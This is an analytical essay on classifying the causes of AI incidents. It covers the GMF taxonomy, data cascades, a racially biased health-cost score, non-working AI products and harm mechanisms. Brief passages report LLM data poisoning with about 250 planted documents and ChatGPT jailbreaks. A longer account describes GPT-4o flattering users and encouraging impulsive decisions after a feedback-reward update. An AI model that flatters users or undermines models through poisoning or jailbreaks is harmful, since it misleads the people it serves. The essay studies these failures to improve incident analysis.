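*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), designed for the AI Incident Database. GMF also allows several causes for one incident, but they are much narrower than Hoffmann's six harm mechanisms. Coders may enter a cause that no report mentions. Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often find out how it worked, but they seldom know exactly why it failed. GMF coders therefore start with the system's purpose and reason towards the cause, using similar incidents and their own technical knowledge.

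### Three linked sets of labels

| Label set | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI system goals | The task the system was performing | Translation, face recognition |
| AI methods and technologies | How its makers built it | Transformer neural network, collaborative filtering |
| AI failure causes | Technical reasons for the harmful behaviour | Concept drift, distributional bias |

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users liked. Concept drift occurs when the patterns a system learned no longer hold, and distributional bias is, roughly, a skew in the system's training data.

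GMF uses open tagging, so coders create labels as they need them rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. Labels stay general ("Clustering" rather than "K-means clustering") so that many incidents can share them. They form a single list with no broader or narrower levels.

For each label, coders attach a supporting passage from a report (a snippet), write a comment explaining their reasoning, and mark the label as "known" or "potential". According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident and a potential one "probably" did. Coders should therefore leave out a cause they consider possible but unlikely.

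### From the goal to the failure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Read the reports and code the system's goal.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal, along with the methods that coders assigned to them.
3. Gather what specialists know about the incident and about systems of this kind.
4. Choose the likely methods.
5. Search again, this time for incidents with the same method.
6. Choose the likely failure causes.

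Pittaras and McGregor write step 4 in conditional probability notation, as M | I, G, M_H, T. The coder looks for the methods M that are likely given the incident's reports I, its goal G, the methods M_H in similar incidents and the technical community's knowledge T. Step 6 has the same form, with failure causes in place of methods. Coders don't calculate anything, but the notation shows that they use earlier labels as evidence for new ones.

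Inferring the cause of a failure from other systems with the same task is reasonable if such systems tend to have similar designs and weaknesses. The inference is less secure than it is for aircraft, because two translation systems may share only their purpose, whereas two aircraft accidents may involve an identical part.

### The "good morning" arrest

The paper's worked example is Incident 72. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. Facebook's software translated his Arabic caption, "good morning", as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. The bulldozer added to their suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before, according to Magid (2017) in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. Police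 released him once they realised the mistake.

The goal, "Translation", is obvious from the reports. A search for the same goal finds two other incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a Chinese app translated a phrase for "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The coder then turns to what specialists know about translation models, including that they perform poorly on languages with little training data and tend to learn biases. One news report also mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks. The coder infers two methods, "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (learning what words mean from the contexts in which they appear), and two failure causes, "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

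The AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* record shows how much of this is conjecture. One snippet is a general remark that Arabic has many dialects and is hard for translation software. It comes from a report by the campaign group Privacy International, which is also in the database. The coder's comment begins with "Presumably" and infers that the training data did not adequately represent the dialect in the caption. No report in the record confirms this, but readers who doubt it can see the evidence behind it.

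Facebook's own account of its software supports the method label "Neural Network". Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, published that August, describes a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. Facebook had launched convolutional networks, another type, only for translation from English into French and German. The news report in the worked example mentions both types, so a coder who relied on it might have added a "Convolutional" label, which was probably wrong for an Arabic caption, whereas "Neural Network" covers both types.

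The failure label is harder to check. Facebook apologised through an engineering manager, who said only that its systems had made an error, according to The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017). Readers of a linguistics blog proposed several explanations in the comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017):

- The caption used a colloquial verb that might have been missing from the texts on which Facebook trained its software.
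- The software might have treated an unfamiliar word as a misspelling. Changing one letter gives "slaughter them", and dropping one gives a verb that can mean "hurt".
- It might have chosen a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack in the morning".
- It might have translated from Arabic to Hebrew through English, losing the context on the way.

"Limited Training Data" fits the first explanation well. It also fits the fourth, because developers translate through English when they have too few direct examples. It may fit the second too, if the word was unfamiliar because there was too little data. But the fixes differ, since collecting more colloquial Arabic would not necessarily stop the software from guessing at misspellings. "Distributional Bias" has less support, since most of these explanations involve scarce rather than skewed data. This evidence supports coding "Limited Training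 Data" as "potential", but it does not support coding either label as "known".

The record's 26 reports provide fewer than 26 independent accounts of the incident. Several, including the one from The Alternative Daily, rely on a story in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which is also in the record. The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that police confirmed the mistaken arrest and release but would neither confirm nor deny the rest of the Haaretz account. One of the 26 is a discussion thread on a technology forum, and another concerns a Kansas trooper who used Google Translate at a traffic stop.

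### The 2023 trial and the coverage since

By early 2023, researchers and engineers with doctoral-level knowledge of machine learning or AI safety had applied GMF to 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, and marked 51% of the labels as only potential.

That last figure probably understates the doubt about causes, because it includes labels for goals. The averages imply about 304 labels in all. About 156 of them were marked as potential, and about 49 of the 304 were for goals. Coders are rarely unsure of a goal, and the database now lists only three potential goals, each on a single incident. If every goal in the trial was known, about 61% of the method and failure labels were only potential.

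Pittaras and McGregor estimate that each coder needed 20 to 30 minutes per incident while labels were still being created, and 3 to 5 minutes once suitable labels existed. They expected coding to speed up as the list of labels grew, and planned to open it to volunteers. They don't report how often coders agreed.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes GMF as suitable for large-scale annotation because it can be applied to short and incomplete reports. Its coverage so far doesn't support this, as only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, had GMF labels in 2024. At the estimated five minutes each, one person could have coded the other 560 or so in under 50 hours. Either the estimate was too optimistic, or time was not the main obstacle. Experts may have been hard to recruit, and many of the remaining incidents may not have suited the scheme.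 Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy covered the whole database as of July 2026.

### Causes, symptoms and hazards

These were the most common failure labels on the database's GMF page in 2026, with the number of incidents for each:

| Known failures | Incidents | Potential failures | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
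| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Judging by their names, these labels describe different kinds of things. "Limited Dataset" is a mechanism, since too little data can make a system perform badly. "Generalization Failure" is closer to a symptom, because it means the system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from, whatever the reason. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" names a danger. "Lack of Transparency" is usually a contributing factor, since opacity doesn't itself cause a model's errors but may stop people from finding them.

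The trial's average of 3.78 failure causes per incident may include several labels from the same causal chain. For example, a coder might label a translation error "Limited Dataset", "Generalization Failure" and "Lack of Transparency". The first would be the mechanism, the second its result and the third the reason nobody noticed, so fixing the dataset might prevent the whole incident. Pittaras and McGregor give a similar example, in which developers cannot diagnose or fix a distributional bias because the model lacks transparency. Recording both problems is useful, but a flat list cannot show that one label explains another.

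The confidence labels follow the same division. An outsider could often recognise four of the five most common known failures from the system's behaviour or the way people could use it. The potential list has more labels about data and training, such as "Limited Dataset" and "Underfitting" (a model is too simple for its task or has learned too little from its data). Someone who keeps only the known labels, to be safe, will therefore tend to discard the mechanisms an engineer most needs.

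Pittaras and McGregor planned to organise the labels into a hierarchy once coders had applied them independently to more incidents. A hierarchy drawn up after 41 incidents might have suited those incidents and few others.

### When a guess becomes a precedent

Retrieving similar incidents helps only if their labels contain information. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 414*, which also has GMF labels, Facebook translated the Chinese president's name from Burmese into a vulgar English phrase in 2020. The incident has one report, in which the company blames a "technical error". A coder could reasonably infer from Incident 72, an earlier translation error, that the cause was limited training data. The next coder with a translation error would then find two precedents, both based on the same presumption about an Arabic dialect.

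Guesses that are individually reasonable can also produce a misleading total. Suppose sparse data causes 60 of 100 translation errors, faulty handling of misspellings causes the other 40, and nothing in the reports distinguishes the two. A coder who always picks the more likely cause will enter sparse data in the database for all 100 errors, and future coders will treat those entries as evidence.

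GMF has some protection against this. Users can separate known labels from potential ones and use the snippets and comments to trace a conclusion to its source. Paeth and colleagues, who include both of GMF's designers, add that editors can upgrade or downgrade a label during review. These safeguards work for anyone who reads individual records, but someone who counts labels will probably never open the comments. The published procedure also doesn't require a label based on potential precedents to be marked as potential.

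The designers treat disagreement between coders as a sign that the system is opaque and hard to diagnose. That may be true, but coders can also disagree because two labels overlap, as "Limited Dataset" and "Distributional Bias" easily could. The designers also planned to show new coders the labels that others had already chosen, to encourage them to consider other views. This could well improve individual labels, but agreement would then be weaker evidence that a label is right, because the coders would no longer be independent.

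Wrong guesses about causes matter less when people use the labels to search for incidents. In 2024 the database used GMF for "risk checklists", which retrieved past incidents by the goals, methods and failures that a user thought might apply to their own system. A developer of translation software who finds Incident 72 this way can test the software on colloquial Arabic even if the coder was wrong about the cause.

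### Incidents and methods that don't fit

Even a correct technical cause would explain only part of Incident 72. The mistranslation led to an arrest because officers acted on it, and according to Haaretz no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. If one had, the arrest would probably have been prevented, even with the same software. GMF's failure causes are technical, so none covers the lack of a human check. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and planned to bring in specialists in ethics, governance and human factors.

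Misuse without any technical failure is a bigger gap. Paeth and colleagues reply that coders need not apply GMF to such incidents, and mention an ongoing discussion of how to identify non-technical causes. Leaving these incidents out is consistent, but it excludes a large part of a database in which about half of recent incidents are intentional. Labels such as "Misinformation Generation Hazard" may be a way to include some cases where the system did what its user asked.

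Method labels also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on pre-transformer technology would now put most incidents under "other", while constantly revising the scheme would make old and new figures hard to compare. Open tagging reduces the need for "other" because coders can add a label such as "Transformer" when they need it. But comparing figures over time is still hard, because incidents coded before a label existed will lack it unless somebody recodes them.

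Newer methods may also be harder to confirm. Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for image recognition, are a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39. "Transformer" is a potential technology in 33 incidents and a known one in at most 26, the figure for the fifth most common known technology. Coders have thus inferred the transformer label more often than they have been nearly certain of it. Where they inferred it, the search for precedents in step 5 starts from a guess about the method.

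## When is bad data the cause?

Several common GMF labels, such as "Limited Dataset" and "Distributional Bias", identify a system's data as the cause of an incident. That is often plausible, since most AI systems learn from data, but the fault could be anything from a camera that slipped to a company that measured the wrong thing. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied how such faults arise and why developers discover them late. They use the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further, compounding problems later in a project.

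### How data cascades develop

The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners for about 75 minutes each in mid-2020. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. They were building systems for cancer diagnosis, lending, landslide detection and other uses in which errors can hurt people or wildlife. In all, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more. The cascades had four main triggers:

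| Trigger | Practitioners affected | How the fault arises | When developers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changeable physical world | 54.7% | Developers train on clean data, then cameras slip, lenses gather dust or people change their habits | Almost always in use, sometimes after two to three years |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Developers decide what to discard, or what counts as a correct label, without subject experts | Mostly after building the model, from poor performance or clients' complaints |
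| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Nurses, patrollers or farmers collect data on top of their own jobs, often for little or no extra pay | Well into deployment |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Developers guess at missing details, such as when someone took a measurement | During manual reviews, often by chance |

Sambasivan and colleagues trace all four to the low value the field places on data work. New models bring publications and jobs, and courses teach with small, clean datasets. Developers therefore start difficult projects with little practice in collecting data, and 74% of those interviewed had to collect it from scratch.

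A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After deployment, patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. The immediate cause was the missing records, but the underlying cause was that the developers had consulted the patrollers too late. A coder who records only "missing data" would leave out the late consultation, which is the cause the next team could most easily change.

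The 92% figure is a share of practitioners, not of incidents. The practitioners described their own experiences, and the researchers developed their categories through discussion and did not calculate intercoder reliability. Many cascades ended in wasted work or an abandoned project, which no incident database would record. The delays matter more for coding, because if a fault takes two years to appear, the people who collected the data may have left by the time a journalist asks what went wrong.

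### Six data faults and the evidence for each

A codebook needs narrower categories than "bad data", because each kind of data fault requires different evidence. The examples below of missing groups, wrong labels and stale data are based on interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues.

| Fault | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing groups | 90% of a medical dataset comes from one hospital | The make-up of the training data compared with the people the system serves, and error rates for each group |
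| Wrong labels | 10–15% of an insurer's past decisions on claims were wrong | Experts' fresh labels for a sample of the same records |
| Poor proxy | Developers use patients' costs to represent their needs | The developers' stated aim, and a separate measure of it |
| Stale data | A model from the first day of the COVID-19 pandemic is still in use on day 100 | The dates of the training data, and error rates over time |
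| Contamination | Test questions get into the training data | A search of the training data for those questions, and scores on new ones |
| Poisoning | An attacker plants harmful documents | The planted documents, their origin, and the behaviour of a model trained without them |

Different faults in training data can cause the same failure. Arnold and Toner imagine an app that misses cancers on dark skin. Such an app may have learned from too few images of dark skin, or from enough images in which doctors had wrongly labelled some cancers as harmless. Collecting more images would help in the first case, but in the second it would add more of the same errors.

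Contamination seldom harms anyone directly. It usually inflates test scores, making a weak system appear ready for use. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) includes it among failures that standard measurements do not reveal. In an incident, it would normally be a contributing factor.

Poisoning is probably the hardest kind of bad data to find by inspection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents from a collection of 100 million would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

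### A health-care score that predicted cost

American health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra care, and it is an unusually well-documented example of a poor proxy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students. The researchers had the score's inputs, objective and predictions, and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for the programme.

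Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The software predicted what each patient's care would cost the following year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

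Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. A forecast that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' need for care. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

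To test the effect of predicting cost, they trained three new predictors in the same way and changed only the label, the outcome that each predictor learned to forecast. They then compared the top 3% of patients by predicted risk:

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk group | That group's share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
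| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although the predictor became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of the original score.

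The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Data, specification or organisational choice?

A coder could defend three different labels for this case, each of which suggests a different remedy:

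- **Data.** The cost records reflected unequal access to care. The remedy is to collect better measurements of health.
- **Specification.** The programme was for patients with the greatest needs, but the software looked for the most expensive ones. The remedy is to change what it predicts.
- **Organisational choice.** Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. The remedy is for buyers and evaluators to test scores against patients' health, separately by race, before using them.

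Even Obermeyer and colleagues describe the fault in two ways. They discuss it as "problem formulation", the task of turning a vague aim into something a system can predict, but also recommend changing the data that developers give the algorithm. Both are accurate, because a label is part of the dataset and also defines the objective.

A test like the one for the two blackouts can separate data faults from specification faults. The fault was in the data if complete, error-free records of whatever the system learned to predict would have prevented the failure. Otherwise, it was in the specification. Perfect cost records would not have helped here, so specification is the better code. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have helped either, because it would only have improved the cost forecasts. By contrast, if an insurer wants a system to predict correct claims decisions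 but trains it on past decisions that contain mistakes, the fault is in the data, because correcting the mistakes would solve the problem.

Here too, the answer depends on what the developers wanted. The care programme existed partly to save money. If that had been its only purpose, the score would have met its specification, and critics would have to object to the hospital's aim rather than the software. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical emergencies. Total cost is therefore a doubtful target even for a hospital trying to save money.

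The organisational label can apply alongside either of the others, because it explains why nobody corrected the fault earlier. A codebook could record it as a separate facet. The AI Incident Database lists this case as *Incident 124* and names Optum as the alleged developer. Its machine-assigned MIT labels are AI, unintentional and post-deployment, under unfair discrimination, and they fit all three explanations equally well.

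### Why "biased training data" is often a guess

Outsiders rarely have the access that made this diagnosis possible. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without a system's training data, objective and prediction method, researchers can only guess why it treats groups differently. The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, which is evidence against the explanation that the training data contained too few Black patients. Someone who saw only the unequal scores might well have guessed that explanation.

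GMF coders in the AI Incident Database have marked "Distributional Bias" as known more often than as potential, yet news reports hardly ever include training data. In many of the known cases, coders probably inferred skewed data from the system's skewed behaviour. That inference is reasonable for marking a cause as potential but not as known, because a poor proxy, wrong labels or a badly chosen decision threshold can produce the same behaviour.

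*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which GMF coders attributed to distributional bias. With more information, investigators can distinguish such a cause from others, such as faulty instructions to the people who rate a model's answers during training. The fixes are very different, since the first may require filtering millions of documents and the second requires rewriting the instructions. The paper recommends that developers keep a log for every new version of a model, listing changes to its training data, feedback and learning methods.

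A log can narrow down the possible causes, but confirming one usually takes an experiment. In a commentary on the health-care case, Kusner and Loftus explain that many different causal accounts can fit the same dataset. Investigators therefore need outside knowledge or a test in which they change only one thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label. For a large language model, such a test could mean repeating part of its training, which few outsiders could afford even if the developer allowed it.

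Sometimes the company using the system has little evidence either. Bajaj found that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were "silent", meaning neither monitoring nor evaluation had detected the failure. Bad training data could make a language model give a wrong answer, but an out-of-date document index or a provider's unannounced update could produce the same answer.

Data faults, like other slow-acting causes, may also be under-represented in incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues give sudden, dramatic harm to individual consumers a high chance of inclusion, but give only a moderate chance to algorithmic bias cases revealed by lawsuits and to incidents found in academic surveys.

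### Data and feedback in deployed language models

OpenAI, which had the necessary access, has published two detailed accounts of a recent case. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

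This case has the same structure as the health-care case. The ratings may have recorded users' approval accurately, but approval was a poor proxy for what was good for them, so this was mainly a specification fault. There was also an organisational failure, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

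OpenAI itself was unsure how much each change had contributed. The update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it was impossible to tell from the improvement that followed which one was responsible.

OpenAI was more confident about why its models had a harmless habit of frequently mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward signal for good answers had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop during training then spread the habit to other modes.

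OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered words for creatures out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with that personality, so a coder who examined only that model would probably blame its training data and miss the reward signal that had started the problem.

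## How are products that never worked, or were wrongly deployed, coded?

Blaming the data or the objective assumes that better data or a better objective would have produced a working system. Yet some products cannot do what their sellers promise, and others work but do damage where people deploy them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses the first kind. It argues that researchers, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to whether AI systems work at all, and propose rules for using a system ethically without first checking that it provides any benefit. A lie detector that guesses at random, for example, would pass a test for equal error rates between groups.

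### Four ways of not working

Raji and colleagues analysed case studies and sorted the failures into four classes. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review of research for governments, reproduces their taxonomy. The table below gives an incident that fits each class. The dispatch system and the legal tool are cases from *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026).

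| Class | Subclasses | An incident that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | In 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software to predict from a photograph whether someone was a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Design failures; implementation failures; missing safety features | A system that decided when to send staff into the field raised false alarms, and the staff responsible could not turn it off |
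| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; failure under adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | A Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | Legal Genius AI, allegedly trained on South African precedents, invented cases that a legal team put in an urgent court filing |

An engineering failure is a feasible task done badly, while a post-deployment failure appears only once a system is used in real conditions. Communication failures concern what people said about a product, so they can accompany any other class. For example, Legal Genius AI made up cases, which is an engineering failure, but the lawyers may have trusted it because of its reputation for local training.

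Outsiders can often find good evidence for a communication failure. Companies publish their advertisements, unlike their training data, and a coder can compare the advertised claims with any independent test. The comparison is harder for general-purpose models, which have no single task to succeed or fail at. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that representative tests of such models are difficult to design, which makes it difficult to say definitely what works. It also suggests that many engineering, post-deployment and communication failures may follow from somebody misjudging what a model can do. In that case, the failure that a coder sees in the news report is only the proximate cause, and the misjudgement is the underlying one.

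### How often is non-working AI the problem?

The best available count partly supports Raji and colleagues. Hoffmann concludes from the 89 AI failures in a random sample of 200 incidents that organisations keep using AI for tasks it "cannot (yet) reliably perform". However, the AI failure category also includes occasional errors by systems that usually work, so a car that misreads one traffic light in a million gets the same code as a product that has never worked.

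A coder needs a failure rate to tell them apart, but a news report about a single event rarely includes one. The case of the voice checker that flagged 97% of recordings of an English test is an exception. A coder could conclude from that figure that the software was useless for finding cheats, without knowing anything about its data or design.

For unintentional incidents, the first thing to establish is whether the system works, because the answer determines whether to repair the product or withdraw it. This is usually not relevant to intentional incidents, since a fraudster's tools do harm by working well. Neither the MIT taxonomy nor the division into specification, robustness and assurance has a category for whether the system works. A codebook could include a facet for whether the system did its task acceptably under normal conditions, with "unknown" as a permitted value that coders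 would probably have to use often.

### When "impossible" goes out of date

A practically impossible task is one that makes sense but is beyond the available data or methods, so the label depends on the date. Nobody could provide a fully driverless taxi service in 2015, but Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The label would still be right for a service that was sold and failed in 2015, because buyers then needed to know not to rely on it. For a similar failure today, a coder should look for an engineering fault instead.

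Coders should therefore judge whether a task was feasible at the time of the incident, and record the date and the evidence. Otherwise, someone who codes old incidents with current systems in mind will blame engineers for failing at tasks that nobody could do then. Coders can also easily make the opposite mistake and treat a task as permanently impossible because several products failed at it, when those failures show only that it is hard.

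Conceptual impossibility is more durable because it depends on the task rather than on the state of technology. A face does not contain the information that someone has committed a crime, so a better model cannot extract it. Software can still score well on a test without detecting criminality, either by learning to tell police photographs from other portraits or by predicting who gets convicted, which depends partly on whom the police stop.

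Even so, whether "conceptually impossible" is the right code depends on what the seller claimed. Predicting convictions from photographs is possible to some degree, though there are strong reasons not to do it. If the seller promised only that, the code would be wrong, and the objection would be to the product's purpose.

### Harm from systems that work

Hoffmann's six mechanisms cover more than broken products. They come from a close study of over 200 incidents, in which CSET researchers traced the "chain of harm", the events between a system's deployment and the damage. Hoffmann then checked the categories on the random sample of 200, because the original incidents were not randomly selected.

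| Mechanism | Definition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | Users do harm against the developers' intentions | Users of the forum 4chan imitated celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Users wrote prompts that got past ChatGPT's safeguards |
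| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants |
| Failure of human oversight | People working with the system do not catch or overrule its errors | Doctors rely on a flawed score for the risk of opioid misuse |
| Integration harm | A working system does unintended damage in its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable shifts |

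In 48 of the 200 incidents, there was too little information about the model to tell harm by design from misuse. The remedies differ because the developer intends the harm in harm by design, but only the user intends it in misuse. When a case could be either harm by design or integration harm, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule is fair for outsiders who cannot see a company's deliberations, but integration harm will therefore include some cases of recklessness.

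At Starbucks, scheduling software matched shifts to predicted customer numbers, which saved the company money but gave workers short notice and widely varying hours. The forecasts may have been excellent, so improving them would not have helped, but a rule about minimum notice might have. After Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, officers went out on about 70 calls a day because of its alerts. According to a 2024 evaluation, they then took longer to reach people who had phoned for help and were less likely to make an arrest.

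Coding an incident as integration harm assumes that the product works. If most of ShotSpotter's alerts were for fireworks, the police would have been responding to false alarms, and "AI failure" would be at least as good a label. The evidence about response times is the same whether or not the detector is accurate. A coder who chooses integration harm without checking the detector's accuracy makes the assumption that Raji and colleagues object to.

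As Hoffmann points out, integration harm is probably under-represented in the database, like other undramatic harms. News outlets seldom report on a worker whose hours change every week, for example.

### Why human checks fail

"Failure of human oversight" covers at least two problems, one of them psychological. People tend to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is (automation bias) and to stay close to a number once they have seen it (anchoring). Hoffmann suggests that both biases explain why the reviewers confirmed more than half of the flagged English tests. This is a plausible inference, but it is unclear whether the reviewers were experts or had any training in comparing voices.

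The other problem is institutional pressure. NarxCare, a tool built on an American database of prescriptions, scores each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors. But many states require doctors to consult the programme before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, perhaps even when they know it is wrong, and patients in severe pain have trouble getting medicine.

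Training might reduce automation bias, but it would not help a doctor who fears prosecution. Even its effect on the bias may be small. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI distrusted it excessively and made less accurate decisions, and other research in which explanations of a system's output made biases worse. A codebook that separated "did not notice the error" from "noticed but could not act" would therefore be more useful than one with a single oversight code. News reports often contain enough detail to choose between the two codes, because the people involved can describe what they knew.

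### Design errors in workplace incidents

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues look for the cause in the product's design. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search all 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to November 2025. It picked out 286 in which people or organisations used AI to do or manage work, excluding malicious uses. The researchers also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks, such as drafting a legal document. For each task, they asked which trait an AI system should have from each of 12 opposite pairs, such as "practical" and "imaginative". They kept the 214 of the 286 incidents that involved at least one of these tasks.

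The traits serve as error classes. For each task in an incident, the model judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted (a mismatch). A mismatch counted as a cause if the model judged that the incident would not have happened without it. By this test, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%.

The most common mismatches, as shares of the task cases in which a mismatch led to an incident, were:

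- The system was basic when workers wanted it to be precise (58.8%).
- It was simple when they wanted it to be insightful (26.9%).
- It treated everyone alike when they wanted it to adapt to individuals (24.1%).

Some sectors had their own pattern of failure. In legal work, systems were often too imaginative, which usually meant they invented references. In human resources, they were too fast and final when staff wanted decisions they could explain and challenge. No incident arose because a system was too warm or too easy to understand.

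The 84% is less informative than it looks, because nearly any error could count as a mismatch between "basic" and "precise". The prompt defines "basic" as "fast and simple even if less perfect" and "precise" as highly skilled, and hardly any worker wants an inaccurate system. Invented court cases are also wrong answers, even if the system that produced them is called imaginative. Many of these "design errors" may simply be products that did not work, and their developers already knew that precision was desirable.

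The selection of incidents also raises the figure. The researchers counted a task only if the AI's use in it was the main source of the incident. This excluded cases in which AI played a smaller part, which would presumably have shown fewer mismatches. If none of the 72 excluded incidents involved a mismatch, the share would fall to 63% of the original 286 incidents.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also assign responsibility for mismatches, attributing one to developers if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers did not want. They report the developers' share as 74%, although their counts (293 of 378 task cases) give 78%. The result shows that developers as a group tend to favour speed and simplicity more than workers do. It does not show that a particular team made that choice before a particular incident, because the surveyed developers did not necessarily build any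 of the systems involved.

The approach is more convincing where the record shows what a company was aiming for. Amazon's software for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed people largely on punctuality, with little human feedback, and penalised drivers for traffic and bad weather. Human resources staff said in the survey that they would want such a system to be explainable and open to challenge. However, the harm fell on the drivers, whose preferences were not compared. Under Hoffmann's scheme, the case could be integration harm, as at Starbucks, or an AI failure if the software misjudged who was a bad driver.

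### One false alarm, three codes

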